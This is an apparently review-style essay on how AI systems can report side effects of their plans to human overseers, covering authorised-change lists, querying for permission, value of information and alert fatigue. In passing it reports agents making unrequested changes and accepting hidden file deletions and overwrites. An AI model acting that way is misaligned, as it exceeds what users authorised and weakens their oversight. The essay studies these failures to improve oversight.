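Even a well-grouped list will contain much that the operators already know. One way to shorten it is to write down the allowed consequences in advance and subtract them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for AI agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. For each of 201 tasks, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorised, and they compared these with the changes the agent made:

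$$\text{extra changes} = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

$W$ is the set of changes the agent made, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ is the set the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ contains a few bookkeeping changes. Eleven models attempted each task once, and 15.2% of the runs included extra changes. The rate was about 21–22% when the task involved a recurring series, a thread or related items in several tools, compared with 9.4% when the target was mostly unconnected to other items.

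Subtraction works well here because the software records each change as a separate item after it happens. A system that plans a cancer cure has only predictions, which are not already divided into separate items. Even in office software, people disagree about what a request covers. Three people who had not written the study checked a sample of the changes. A majority of them reached a clear verdict on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but they could not settle some others.

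If the list leaves out an effect the operators expect, they only get an unnecessary entry in the report. A heading that is too broad is more dangerous, because harmful effects can fall under it and go unreported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filesystem that shows a coding agent which files each command has created, changed or deleted, and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. The researchers tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage. The agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight of them.

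In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal for a deployment. An installation script overwrote two settings files, and the agent considered the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation". A list of allowed effects that included "changes made by deployment" would also have kept the deletion out of a report. In the experiment, the user could still see the deletion and reject it, because the filesystem listed it separately.

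Allowed consequences therefore need limits. The heading "Hospitals lose income" could cover the closure of a region's only hospital, so the operators might allow only losses that result from having fewer patients and don't exceed a set amount. Each limit makes the heading safer but takes work to write.

The causal test for follow-on effects suggested by Taylor and colleagues might do part of this. Lindner and colleagues describe the test using a graph of causes and effects, in which the consequences of the task are the nodes that the goal state leads to. They leave open how to treat tasks without a distinct goal state, such as keeping a factory running.

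This rule removes too much when used to filter reports. It would drop the collapse of the badly designed house and every other large follow-on effect that Taylor and colleagues wanted the system to report.

A narrower rule would drop an effect only if the plan causes it solely through the goal. The collapse would then stay in the report, because it depends on the design of the house as well as its existence. Paint that copies itself would stay too, because it depends on the choice of paint and not just on the cars being pink. But the result changes with the wording of the goal. If the goal is "every car has this paint on it", the plan causes the copying solely through the goal, so the rule would drop it from the report.

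The narrower rule also leaves out consequences that any success would have. Any cure for cancer would make pension funds pay out for longer, so the rule would leave this effect out of the report even if the operators had never thought about pensions. The rule also needs a reliable causal model, which language-model agents do not come with. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) tested prediction models with an explicit causal structure, but only in small artificial worlds. It says the most important open step is connecting these models to language agents, for example by extracting variables from an agent's tool calls.

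Neither an allowed list nor a causal graph directly shows what the operators know, which is the question in the procedure. Research on robots that explain their plans, called "model reconciliation", comes closer. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) uses the example of a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it moves. Someone who does not know this will find the plan odd. The robot compares its own model with the person's and explains the difference. The method assumes that the robot has the person's model, written in the same planning language as its own.

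These explanations are meant to make the plan look sensible. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a change to the person's model after which the robot's best plan is also the best plan in that model. Even an enormous effect may not matter to this comparison. If operators already think that a certain cure is the best plan, the system has nothing to explain, even if they don't know that the cure will keep replicating outside the patients. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) also considers telling the person every difference between the two models, or only those that concern actions in the plan. To report unexpected effects, a system would need to give something closer to the full set of differences, limited to the plan's effects.

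In practice, nobody can give the system a complete model of what they know. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) has the robot learn about the person's model through rounds of explanation and response, but assumes that the person's model approximates the robot's own. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to predict from the user's question how the two models differ. This avoids writing out the person's model, but it relies on the user asking a question, and a report would need to include effects the operators had no reason to ask about.

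If the system overestimates what the operators know, it leaves out an effect that would have surprised them and nobody notices, so doubtful cases should stay in the report. Many cases will be doubtful because operators' knowledge is often partial. They may know that patients will live longer and know how pensions work, yet never have considered how longer lives will affect pensions. They may expect the population to grow but be wrong by a factor of ten about how much. One operator may also know something that the others do not. As a simple precaution, each operator could write down the effects they expect, with rough sizes, before seeing the system's list.

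### Effects the system cannot foresee

All of these filters work on effects that the system has already predicted. Whether a report can help depends on what both sides foresee:

| | Operators foresee the effect | Operators do not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| System foresees the effect | No report needed | A report helps |
| System does not foresee it | Operators can warn the system if they see the plan | Nobody knows until it happens |

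A lot of research on side effects concerns the bottom row. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines a negative side effect as one that is both undesired and missing from the agent's model. In its example, a robot has to push a box to another place as quickly as possible. The designers modelled everything that affects the robot's speed but not what happens when a box slides over a rug, so the robot makes the rug dirty. Every impact measure would give the dirty rug a score of zero, because the model has no variable for it.

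*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, collects real cases. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it. The problem emerged only after people in Asia began using the machines. The designers had not foreseen it. Customers who slept on the floor might have, but they could have warned the company only if someone had told them how the machine recognised dirt. Operators should therefore see the plan itself as well as the list of effects, because a short list could convince them that there is nothing else to look for.

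Reporting does help with one problem the survey describes. A robot may see that it has scratched a wall without knowing whether anyone minds, and a report lets the operators decide. In the 2022 study, the robot learns about effects outside its model from feedback. In simulations, about 500 random queries to a person substantially reduced the damage, though the box-pushing robot could already tell one surface from another. The study covered only effects that were immediate, predictable once known and not critical to safety. Feedback would come too late to prevent the harm from a cure that had already spread.

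Today's language models can represent rugs, so their omissions have other causes. *ProRAC* (2025) found that when an action affected several objects, models sometimes updated only some of them, and sometimes changed unrelated objects. A report from such a model would omit real effects and include false ones. Predictions can also omit changes that leave no visible trace. As *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out, deleting a file may produce no informative output, so a model that predicts only what the agent will see next can leave out the deletion.

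Newer models still have trouble predicting harm. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could predict safety violations up to six actions ahead in recorded office and household tasks. Some models had fairly high accuracy but missed many of the risky cases. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that always predicts "safe" is right 95% of the time but finds none of the risky ones. Predictions also tended to get worse further ahead. Listing every large effect is harder still, because in some of these tests the models were given the safety rules to check against.

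Sorting also requires roughly correct size estimates. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), a test of predictions about simulated societies, most models did better than chance at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect. But nearly all of them predicted its size less accurately than a guess of "no effect" would have. They overestimated some effects and underestimated others, so multiplying every estimate by the same correction factor would not put the effects in a report in the right order.

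Asking an agent to think its plan through may add little. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in a simulated household, much of the benefit of imagining outcomes came from restating what the agent already knew. Agents also overlook effects they have enough information to predict. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, one agent noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space remained and then downloaded 372 MB of audio files.

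A trial run can reveal effects that nobody predicted. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that lets a command run and then shows what it did, while leaving the original files untouched. Without this filesystem, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. But some effects can't be reversed, such as a program reading a password, and some actions, such as releasing a cure, can't be tried on a copy of the world first. For computer tasks, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate check of the finished run, because people often cannot anticipate unrequested side effects before an agent attempts the task.

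It is hard to estimate how many effects fall in the bottom row. Zhong and colleagues also studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that described both actual or demonstrated harm and the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. This shows that an agent can remain unaware of damage even after causing it, but not how often agents foresee their effects, because people mostly post about failures.

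### What an entry has to say

The person reading a report may not understand an effect even if the system has foreseen it, grouped it and kept it in the report. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which approval requests had shown users a command instead of its effects. One coding agent asked for permission to run a long script that would only replace a word in a file. The researchers' filesystem names the file and shows what has changed.

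In one of their examples, the change adds an attacker's key to a file called "authorized_keys". An expert will see that a stranger can now log in to the computer, but other users may see only a small change to an obscure file. An entry should therefore describe the consequence in terms the operators use, as well as the technical change. Operators also need to know who is affected, how likely the effect is, which step causes it and whether anyone can undo it. They need the baseline too, so they can tell whether "40,000 deaths" means additional deaths or deaths that would have happened anyway.

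Listing unexpected effects is harder if the system's concepts have no human equivalents. In a 2020 survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues noted that researchers generally assume an agent can ask its questions in terms people understand, and called finding such terms largely an open problem. Suppose a system predicts that its cure will change some property of soil bacteria that no biologist has named. It could report what people would eventually observe, such as wheat yields falling by a third within ten years. But the operators would then learn only about the consequences the system had traced, and might approve a change that does more harm later.

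The operators could test whether they have understood an entry by using it to predict something else, such as what will happen to rice. If their prediction differs from the system's, either the entry is missing something important or one of them is wrong about the world, and the operators should find out which before approving the plan.

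## Choosing which effects to ask about

Reporting the largest effects first makes sense if the operators only want to know what will happen, but the system also acts on their answers. The size of an effect does not show how much an answer would help. Some large effects belong to plans that the system could not carry out anyway, and a task may be possible only with permission for one small change.

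*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a method for choosing which side effects a robot should ask about when it can ask about only a few. The method compares what the robot would do after each possible answer, without measuring how large any effect is.

### A robot that needs permission

The robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet and leaves it dirty. The robot could instead go into a room, where it would have to open an inner door after either moving one of two boxes out of the way or taking longer to walk around them. The boxes may contain something fragile. The operators know what is in them, but the robot does not.

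Zhang and colleagues describe the building as a list of features, such as the position of each box and the state of each door, and sort them by what the robot knows:

- Free features are ones the robot knows it may change, such as its own location and the switch.
- Locked features are ones it knows it must not change.
- Unknown features are ones nobody has told it about.

The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the operators say otherwise. The "safely optimal policy" is the plan with the highest reward among those that change only free features.

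Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the robot first discards those that could never matter. It starts by assuming the operators would allow everything. The best plan then crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. Next it assumes they would refuse the carpet. The best plan now moves the first box and opens the inner door, so those are relevant too. It continues until it finds no new relevant features. Each plan it finds is a "dominating policy", meaning the best plan under some combination of permissions, and a feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. The building also has a third box and another closed door, but no combination of permissions would make them worth touching, so the robot never asks about them. The four relevant features have 16 combinations of permissions, and the method can skip 11 because plans it has already found cover them.

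A report on a single plan would leave out the third box too. But here the robot has also looked at the plans it might switch to, so it can tell whether a refusal would delay the task by a few seconds or make it impossible.

### One query about a few features

Suppose the robot may interrupt the operators only once, to ask about $k$ features. It already has a safe but slow route. If it asks about a set of features $q$, and $c$ is the set that the operators would in fact allow, the best it can do afterwards is

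$$u(q, c) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi(q \cap c)} V^{\pi}$$

Here $q \cap c$ contains the features that the robot asked about and got permission for, $\Pi(q \cap c)$ contains the plans that change nothing except those features and the free ones, and $V^{\pi}$ is the reward from plan $\pi$. The robot then chooses

$$q^* = \arg\min_{q}\ \max_{q',\, c}\ \big[\,u(q', c) - u(q, c)\,\big]$$

The robot chooses its query by minimax regret. The regret of asking query $q$ is the reward lost by asking it instead of an alternative query $q'$, given the permissions $c$. For each $q$, the robot finds the $c$ and $q'$ that make this regret largest, and it then asks the query with the smallest worst-case regret. It does not need to know how likely the operators are to allow anything.

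Some invented times show how this works. Say the carpet route takes 10 seconds, moving the first box and opening the door takes 20, moving the second box and opening the door takes 22, and walking around the boxes and opening the door takes 30. A long detour that needs no permission takes 60. If the robot can ask about two features, it has six possible queries:

| Query about | Worst case: the operators would allow only | Seconds lost |
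|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Door and first box | 10 |
| Carpet and first box | Door and first box | 40 |
| Carpet and second box | Door and first box | 40 |
| Door and first box | Carpet | 50 |
| Door and second box | Carpet | 50 |
| Both boxes | Carpet | 50 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. If it chose effects by size, it might well ask about the two boxes, since they are probably the heaviest things it would move. That query would be useless because the robot cannot use either move without opening the door, so it would take the detour even if the operators agreed to both.

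Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, each an unknown feature. The robot lost no reward for crossing a carpet and a random amount, up to 1, for crossing any other square, so it usually earned more by dirtying carpets. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. The robot could ask one query about $k$ carpets before it moved.

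The method matched an exhaustive search for the best query but was much faster as $k$ grew. A greedy method, which adds features to the query based on which plan currently causes the most regret, did nearly as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. Once the robot could ask about almost everything, even random queries worked well.

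The greedy method tends to use its whole query on one attractive plan. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, its query can lead to a regret of up to 10, compared with 1 for the best query. Something similar happened when the researchers let operators give a third answer about doors, which was that the robot may open a door if it closes it again. The greedy method chose two questions about the same door, while the minimax-regret method chose questions about the door and the carpet. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open is worth very little.

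### Asking until a plan is safe

Often a robot starts without a plan it knows is safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) let the robot ask about one feature at a time. It stops when the operators have allowed all the changes that some plan would make, or when their refusals rule out every plan. The robot uses estimates of how likely the operators are to allow each change, and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

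In their example, both routes to the switch change feature A. One route also changes B and the other also changes C. The operators allow A with probability 0.5, and B and C with probability 0.6 each. If the robot asks about A first, a refusal settles the matter after one question. If they allow A, it asks about B, and it needs to ask about C only if they refuse B. The average number of questions is

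$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3) = 1.7$$

A plausible alternative is to pick the plan most likely to get permission and ask first about the feature in it that the operators are most likely to allow. This puts B first. If they allow B, the robot still has to ask about A. If they refuse B, it asks about C, and then about A unless they refuse C too:

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3) = 2.24$$

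This order wastes questions because permission for B is useless if the operators then refuse A. Sorting by size could produce either order. Suppose the system reports the effects of one route, largest first, and switches to the other route after a refusal. The operators then answer 1.7 questions on average if A is the largest effect, and 2.24 if it is the smallest.

Finding the best order exactly takes too long when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with two lists. The first contains the set of features that each plan would change, here {A, B} and {A, C}. If the operators have refused at least one feature in every set on this list, no safe plan exists. The second contains the blocking sets, the minimal groups of features whose refusal would rule out every plan, here {A} and {B, C}. If the operators have allowed at least one feature in every blocking set, a safe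 plan exists.

Picking items so that every set on a list contains at least one of them is a version of the set-cover problem in computer science. The robot cannot choose whether the operators say yes or no, so it scores each feature by the progress it expects to make on both lists:

$$h(\phi) = p\,\frac{\text{blocking sets containing } \phi}{\text{blocking sets left}} + (1 - p)\,\frac{\text{plans changing } \phi}{\text{plans left}}$$

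$p$ is the probability that the operators allow a change to feature $\phi$. A scores $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{2} = 0.75$, while B and C score 0.5 each, so the robot correctly asks about A first.

The score can still give a poor order. If the operators allow A with probability 0.9 but B and C with probability only 0.1 each, A has the highest score, and starting with it takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about B and C first takes only 2.09 on average, because the operators will probably refuse both, which shows that the task is impossible. A more elaborate score that also estimates the probability that a safe plan exists gives the better order.

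The researchers tested both scores in a six-by-six grid with five walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, using 200 random layouts for each setting. Both scores led to close to the fewest possible questions and beat the simpler rules, and the more elaborate score did slightly better. The simpler rules did about as well only when the operators were very likely or very unlikely to allow most changes. With 14 carpets, finding the best question exactly took about 41 seconds each time, many times longer than using either score. Results were similar in a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets, where the robot had five seconds to compile its lists and sometimes had to work from incomplete ones.

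### When an answer would change the plan

The useless query about the boxes is an instance of a general rule from decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace it to work from the 1960s by Howard and by Raiffa and Schlaifer, and apply it to AI agents that have to choose between asking and acting. The value of asking question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a) \mid y\,] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a)\,]$$

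Here $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $a$ is an action the system could take, and $U(a)$ is how good the operators would find the result. The first term is the expected value of $U(a)$ if the system receives the answer before choosing an action, and the second is the expected value if it chooses now. The system should ask only if the difference is worth more than the operators' time. The difference is zero if the same action is best after every possible answer.

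Suppose operators order a railway between two towns. A direct route is worth 1,000 to them but requires felling one oak. If the oak is protected, a court will block the line and the direct route will be worth nothing. The system assigns a probability of one half to the oak being protected, and the operators know whether it is. A detour that avoids the oak is worth 600. Whichever route the system picks, filling stations on the main road will lose much of their business. The operators may count this as no loss or as a loss of 200, again with equal probability.

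| Effect | Size | Best plan after each answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling stations lose business | 500 | No loss: detour. Loss of 200: detour | 0 |
| One oak comes down | 1 | Ordinary tree: direct route. Protected: detour | 200 |

If the system asks nothing, it chooses the detour. No answer about the filling stations would change that, because both routes affect them equally and the railway would be well worth building even with the worse answer. The choice of route depends on the answer about the oak, yet a report that sorted effects by size would list the oak last.

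*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks with missing facts, including one where a large change in profit doesn't change the best plan. In this task, an agent has to choose the most profitable blend of ingredients for candy, but its records have an outdated price for glucose syrup. The best possible profit is $2,800 at the true price and would be $3,250 at the recorded one. The best blend is the same at both prices, so the agent doesn't need to ask about the syrup. Learning the true price of maltose, however, does change the blend.

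Unlike sorting by size, the rule requires the system to know which answers are possible and how much the operators would care. In the railway example, the system assumed that the operators would never count the lost business as more than 200. If there were a 10% chance that they counted it as 2,000, with the two milder answers still equally likely, the value of asking about it would rise from 0 to 140, because some answers would now stop the project. A system that wrongly rules out this possibility will never ask the question that could correct it. Sorting by size helps guard against such mistakes because it puts the filling stations at the top whatever the system believes about the operators.

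Zhang's robot would also have to ask about the filling stations, but for a different reason. Both routes affect them, so the robot has no permitted plan until the operators agree. In the railway table, operators can dislike an effect and still want the railway. If a query asks only whether an effect is acceptable, some operators would say no to a loss they would gladly accept to get the railway. The query should therefore also state what the operators would give up by refusing.

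The value of one permission can also depend on another. Suppose a plan requires both moving a box and opening a door, and neither permission is useful alone. Each question then has zero value by itself, so a system that evaluates questions one at a time will ask neither. In a ride-share planning task from Tang and colleagues, a 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't affect the best plan given only the agent's records, but it does once the other missing facts are added. The minimax-regret rule avoids this problem, at least for small groups of features, because it evaluates $k$ features together.

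A common alternative is to ask whatever would most reduce the system's uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that such a question can score highly even if the answer has no bearing on the task. Their agent, which estimates the value of information before asking, satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences in household tasks. An agent trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a bad answer, the value-of-information agent often concluded that it should answer first and let the user correct it. Acting first would be wrong for an irreversible effect, such as felling an oak, because the user couldn't undo it afterward.

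Dong and colleagues compared the rule with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model was confident enough. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. How much confidence is enough differs between guessing an animal in a game and making a medical diagnosis, and the rule accounts for this because it includes how bad a wrong answer would be.

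Language models do not seem to follow the rule well without such help. Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with near copies that made no difference, such as the hour by which a different vehicle had to be back. The three models that asked questions regularly each learned 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the useless ones before submitting a plan. On the larger tasks, the preference for useful facts disappeared. Developers do try to steer agents toward the rule. For example, the tool instructions for a coding agent in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) limit questions to decisions where the user's answer changes what the agent does next.

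### What the theory takes for granted

Zhang's robot has a complete model of its building and is uncertain only about what the operators permit. If the model has no feature for a rug, the robot will never ask about the rug. The robot in Anand and Saisubramanian's *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) starts with less knowledge. It has to learn which of its actions have side effects from a limited number of queries. It groups similar situations together and asks more often in the groups where answers have shown its predictions to be wrong. It also chooses how to ask, for instance by requesting approval, a correction or a ranking of two actions, taking into account how much effort each format requires from the person and how likely they are to respond.

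This robot starts by assuming that all its actions are harmless, whereas Zhang's robot treats every unknown change as forbidden. This default matters more than which questions the robot asks. If Zhang's robot chooses its questions badly, it wastes the operators' time or misses a faster route, but it never makes a change they have not approved. Yudkowsky's fallback does not specify a default. If the operators run out of time before they reach the oak at the bottom of the report, someone has to decide whether effects they haven't reviewed count as approved.

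The 2020 paper also assumes that people understand the robot's features. This assumption is easy to meet for carpets and boxes, but harder for the unnamed property of soil bacteria in the previous section. A feature may also be too coarse to ask about, since "May I change the carpet?" covers both leaving a footprint on it and setting it on fire.

Both papers treat the operators' answers as independent, so the robot can't use permission to move one box to predict whether it may move the next. But someone who lets a robot move nine boxes of paper will probably let it move the tenth. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that always get the same answer, and Anand and Saisubramanian group them so that the robot can use one answer in many predictions. One change can also make another unacceptable. The operators might accept the closure of either of two pharmacies but not both, or let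 inner doors stay open only while the outer door is shut. The robot would then have to consider combinations of changes, and in the worst case the number of plans it has to compute grows as fast as the number of possible states of the building.

The assumption that the robot makes no unapproved change, however small, is the hardest to carry over to the real world. It is a sensible precaution in a grid with ten carpets, but a real robot also wears down the floor, warms the air and uses electricity. A plan to cure cancer would have a vast number of such effects. If a plan has 1,000 unknown effects, and each independently has a 99% chance of being allowed by the operators, the chance that they would allow all of them is about 1 in 23,000. A strict rule also forbids any plan with even a slight chance of dirtying the carpet. For chance events, Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting how often the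 robot may end up in an unapproved state instead of forbidding it outright.

An impact measure could supply the missing cut-off. The system would ignore effects below a certain size and use regret or the value of information to choose among the rest. This would make the problem manageable, but the oak scores only 1 and would probably fall below the cut-off. A lower cut-off would include the oak along with thousands of effects that nobody cares about. Filtering by size is therefore an easy way to shorten the list, but it leaves out some small effects that matter a great deal.

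### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A separate line of theory doesn't require a list of effects. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces a series of situations. In each, it can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never observes these probabilities. The agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps safely is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus the agent's.

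The first result is negative. If the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks toward zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the range of possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and with two possible actions it guesses wrong about half the time, on roughly 450,000 steps. If each wrong step carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

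The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a rule from a class simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions where mistakes are recoverable. And what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

$\mu(x, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do there, and $L$ limits how fast the risk can grow with the distance between $x$ and $x'$. The agent learns a default rule from the mentor's answers. It asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As $T$ grows, the agent's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall towards zero.

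*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that must also do its job well where some mistakes are permanent. Without help or other assumptions, the task is hopeless, because the agent cannot tell whether an untried action might lead to lasting success or lasting disaster. When it can ask a mentor for help, its reward per step approaches the mentor's, and it asks less often over time.

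The guarantee is weak in practice. The limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions if one number describes each situation, and about 530,000 if ten are needed. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do.

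Asking about unfamiliar effects also selects different cases from asking about large ones. A cure that keeps replicating outside the patients would be unlike anything in the agent's experience, so the agent would ask about it even if it couldn't predict the consequences. The agent is more likely to miss an effect that builds up gradually. If a mentor has approved the closure of several small pharmacies, the hundredth closure will look much like the earlier ones, and the agent will go ahead without asking unless its description of the situation includes how many pharmacies are left.

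## How many reports people can check

In the comments on Arbital's *Low impact* page, Yudkowsky imagined ten people who check an AI's reports. Each can make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day "without getting sloppy". Their combined attention budget, the number of queries they can check carefully in a given time, is 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones a day. If the AI notices a catastrophic effect but ranks it 1,000th on its list, nobody examines it, so the checks won't prevent it when the AI can act at all.

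In this example, the AI ranks effects by how likely they are to be catastrophic, but the arithmetic is the same for a list sorted by size. If the AI waits and its list stays the same, the team reaches the 1,000th entry on the third day, or on the 25th day if it checks every entry in detail. The team misses the entry if the AI goes ahead before then, or if more than 440 new entries a day are ranked above it.

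### False alarms against missed effects

Yudkowsky was replying to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano had suggested that an AI that cannot learn which changes are important, meaning that people would object to them, could still learn which are big and treat those as possibly important. For illustration, he supposed that 1% of big changes are important.

Suppose a plan has 1,000 big effects, 10 of them important. If the team checks a random 40 in detail, it will find 0.4 important effects on average and none about two-thirds of the time. To find eight of the ten with the same number of checks, the team needs a ranking with eight important effects in the top 40. That is 20% of the effects checked, twenty times the 1% expected from random selection. If the scores of important and harmless effects follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen important effect must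 outrank a randomly chosen harmless one about 97% of the time.

Sorting the reports by size may not put the important ones first. The system has already used size to select the thousand reports, and sorting them by size again helps only if the largest are more often important than the rest.

The table shows a somewhat weaker ranking, in which an important effect ranks above a harmless one 92% of the time. The table assumes the checkers recognise every important effect they read about.

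| Entries checked | Important effects found in random order | Important effects found in the better order | Important effects missed in the better order | False alarms in the better order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 34.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 92.5 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 191.3 |
| 440 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 430.3 |

Raising the cut-off from 40 entries to 100 adds about 30 false alarms for each extra important effect included, while raising it from 200 to 440 adds about 250 for each. Yudkowsky thought Christiano expected a few obvious things to check. Yudkowsky feared that any procedure strong enough to catch the disasters would also raise a huge number of false alarms, because the AI would lack the information and ability to tell the two apart.

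### What false alarms do to attention

Even if the operators had time to check everything, reading 440 entries instead of 40 would find more important effects only if their chance of recognising one stayed above about 59% of what it was with 40. Hospitals have long records showing that staff pay less attention to alarms when most are false.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 12.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition needed action, compared with 1.0% on an ordinary ward, which is the same as Christiano's figure. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm in a room with no staff in it if the same patient had set off many needless alarms in the previous two hours. The study was too small to rule out other explanations,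 such as a heavier workload. The nurses also knew they were being filmed, although only four said that this made them respond faster.

The later study *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. But nurses took 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 minutes otherwise.

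So the nurses were still listening, and seem to have used the type of alarm to decide whether to hurry. Operators could safely do the same if the headings in a report reliably marked the worst effects. But they would be slow to notice a catastrophe listed under a dull heading such as "changes in soil bacteria".

### Warnings about drugs

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and doctors can usually override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of these warnings, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Restricting warnings to the worst interactions doesn't necessarily help. At a hospital in Leuven, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about "very severe"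 interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

Overriding a warning can be the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) studied medical practices where the software already left out many unimportant warnings. The researchers sampled overrides from the 62 people who overrode the most warnings and judged 68.2% of the sampled overrides appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of conditions such as dangerously low blood pressure. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

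Some overrides clearly draw on what the doctor knows. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers that appeared only for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Doctors overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% of those for other patients. Other overrides look more like habit. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) reports a review of medical records in which only 7.3% of the alerts were appropriate. Yet when doctors responded wrongly, the alert was appropriate almost twice as often as it was inappropriate.

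*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 earlier reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a way researchers could measure. Override rates are a poor substitute because they don't show why people override warnings. Doctors may be tired of warnings if they override every type at a similarly high rate, in which case showing them fewer would help. But if they wrongly override one type in particular, they may underestimate that danger, and a clearer explanation would help more.

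Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses. Operators could measure this rate by mixing entries with known answers into each report, though checking those entries would take up some of their limited attention.
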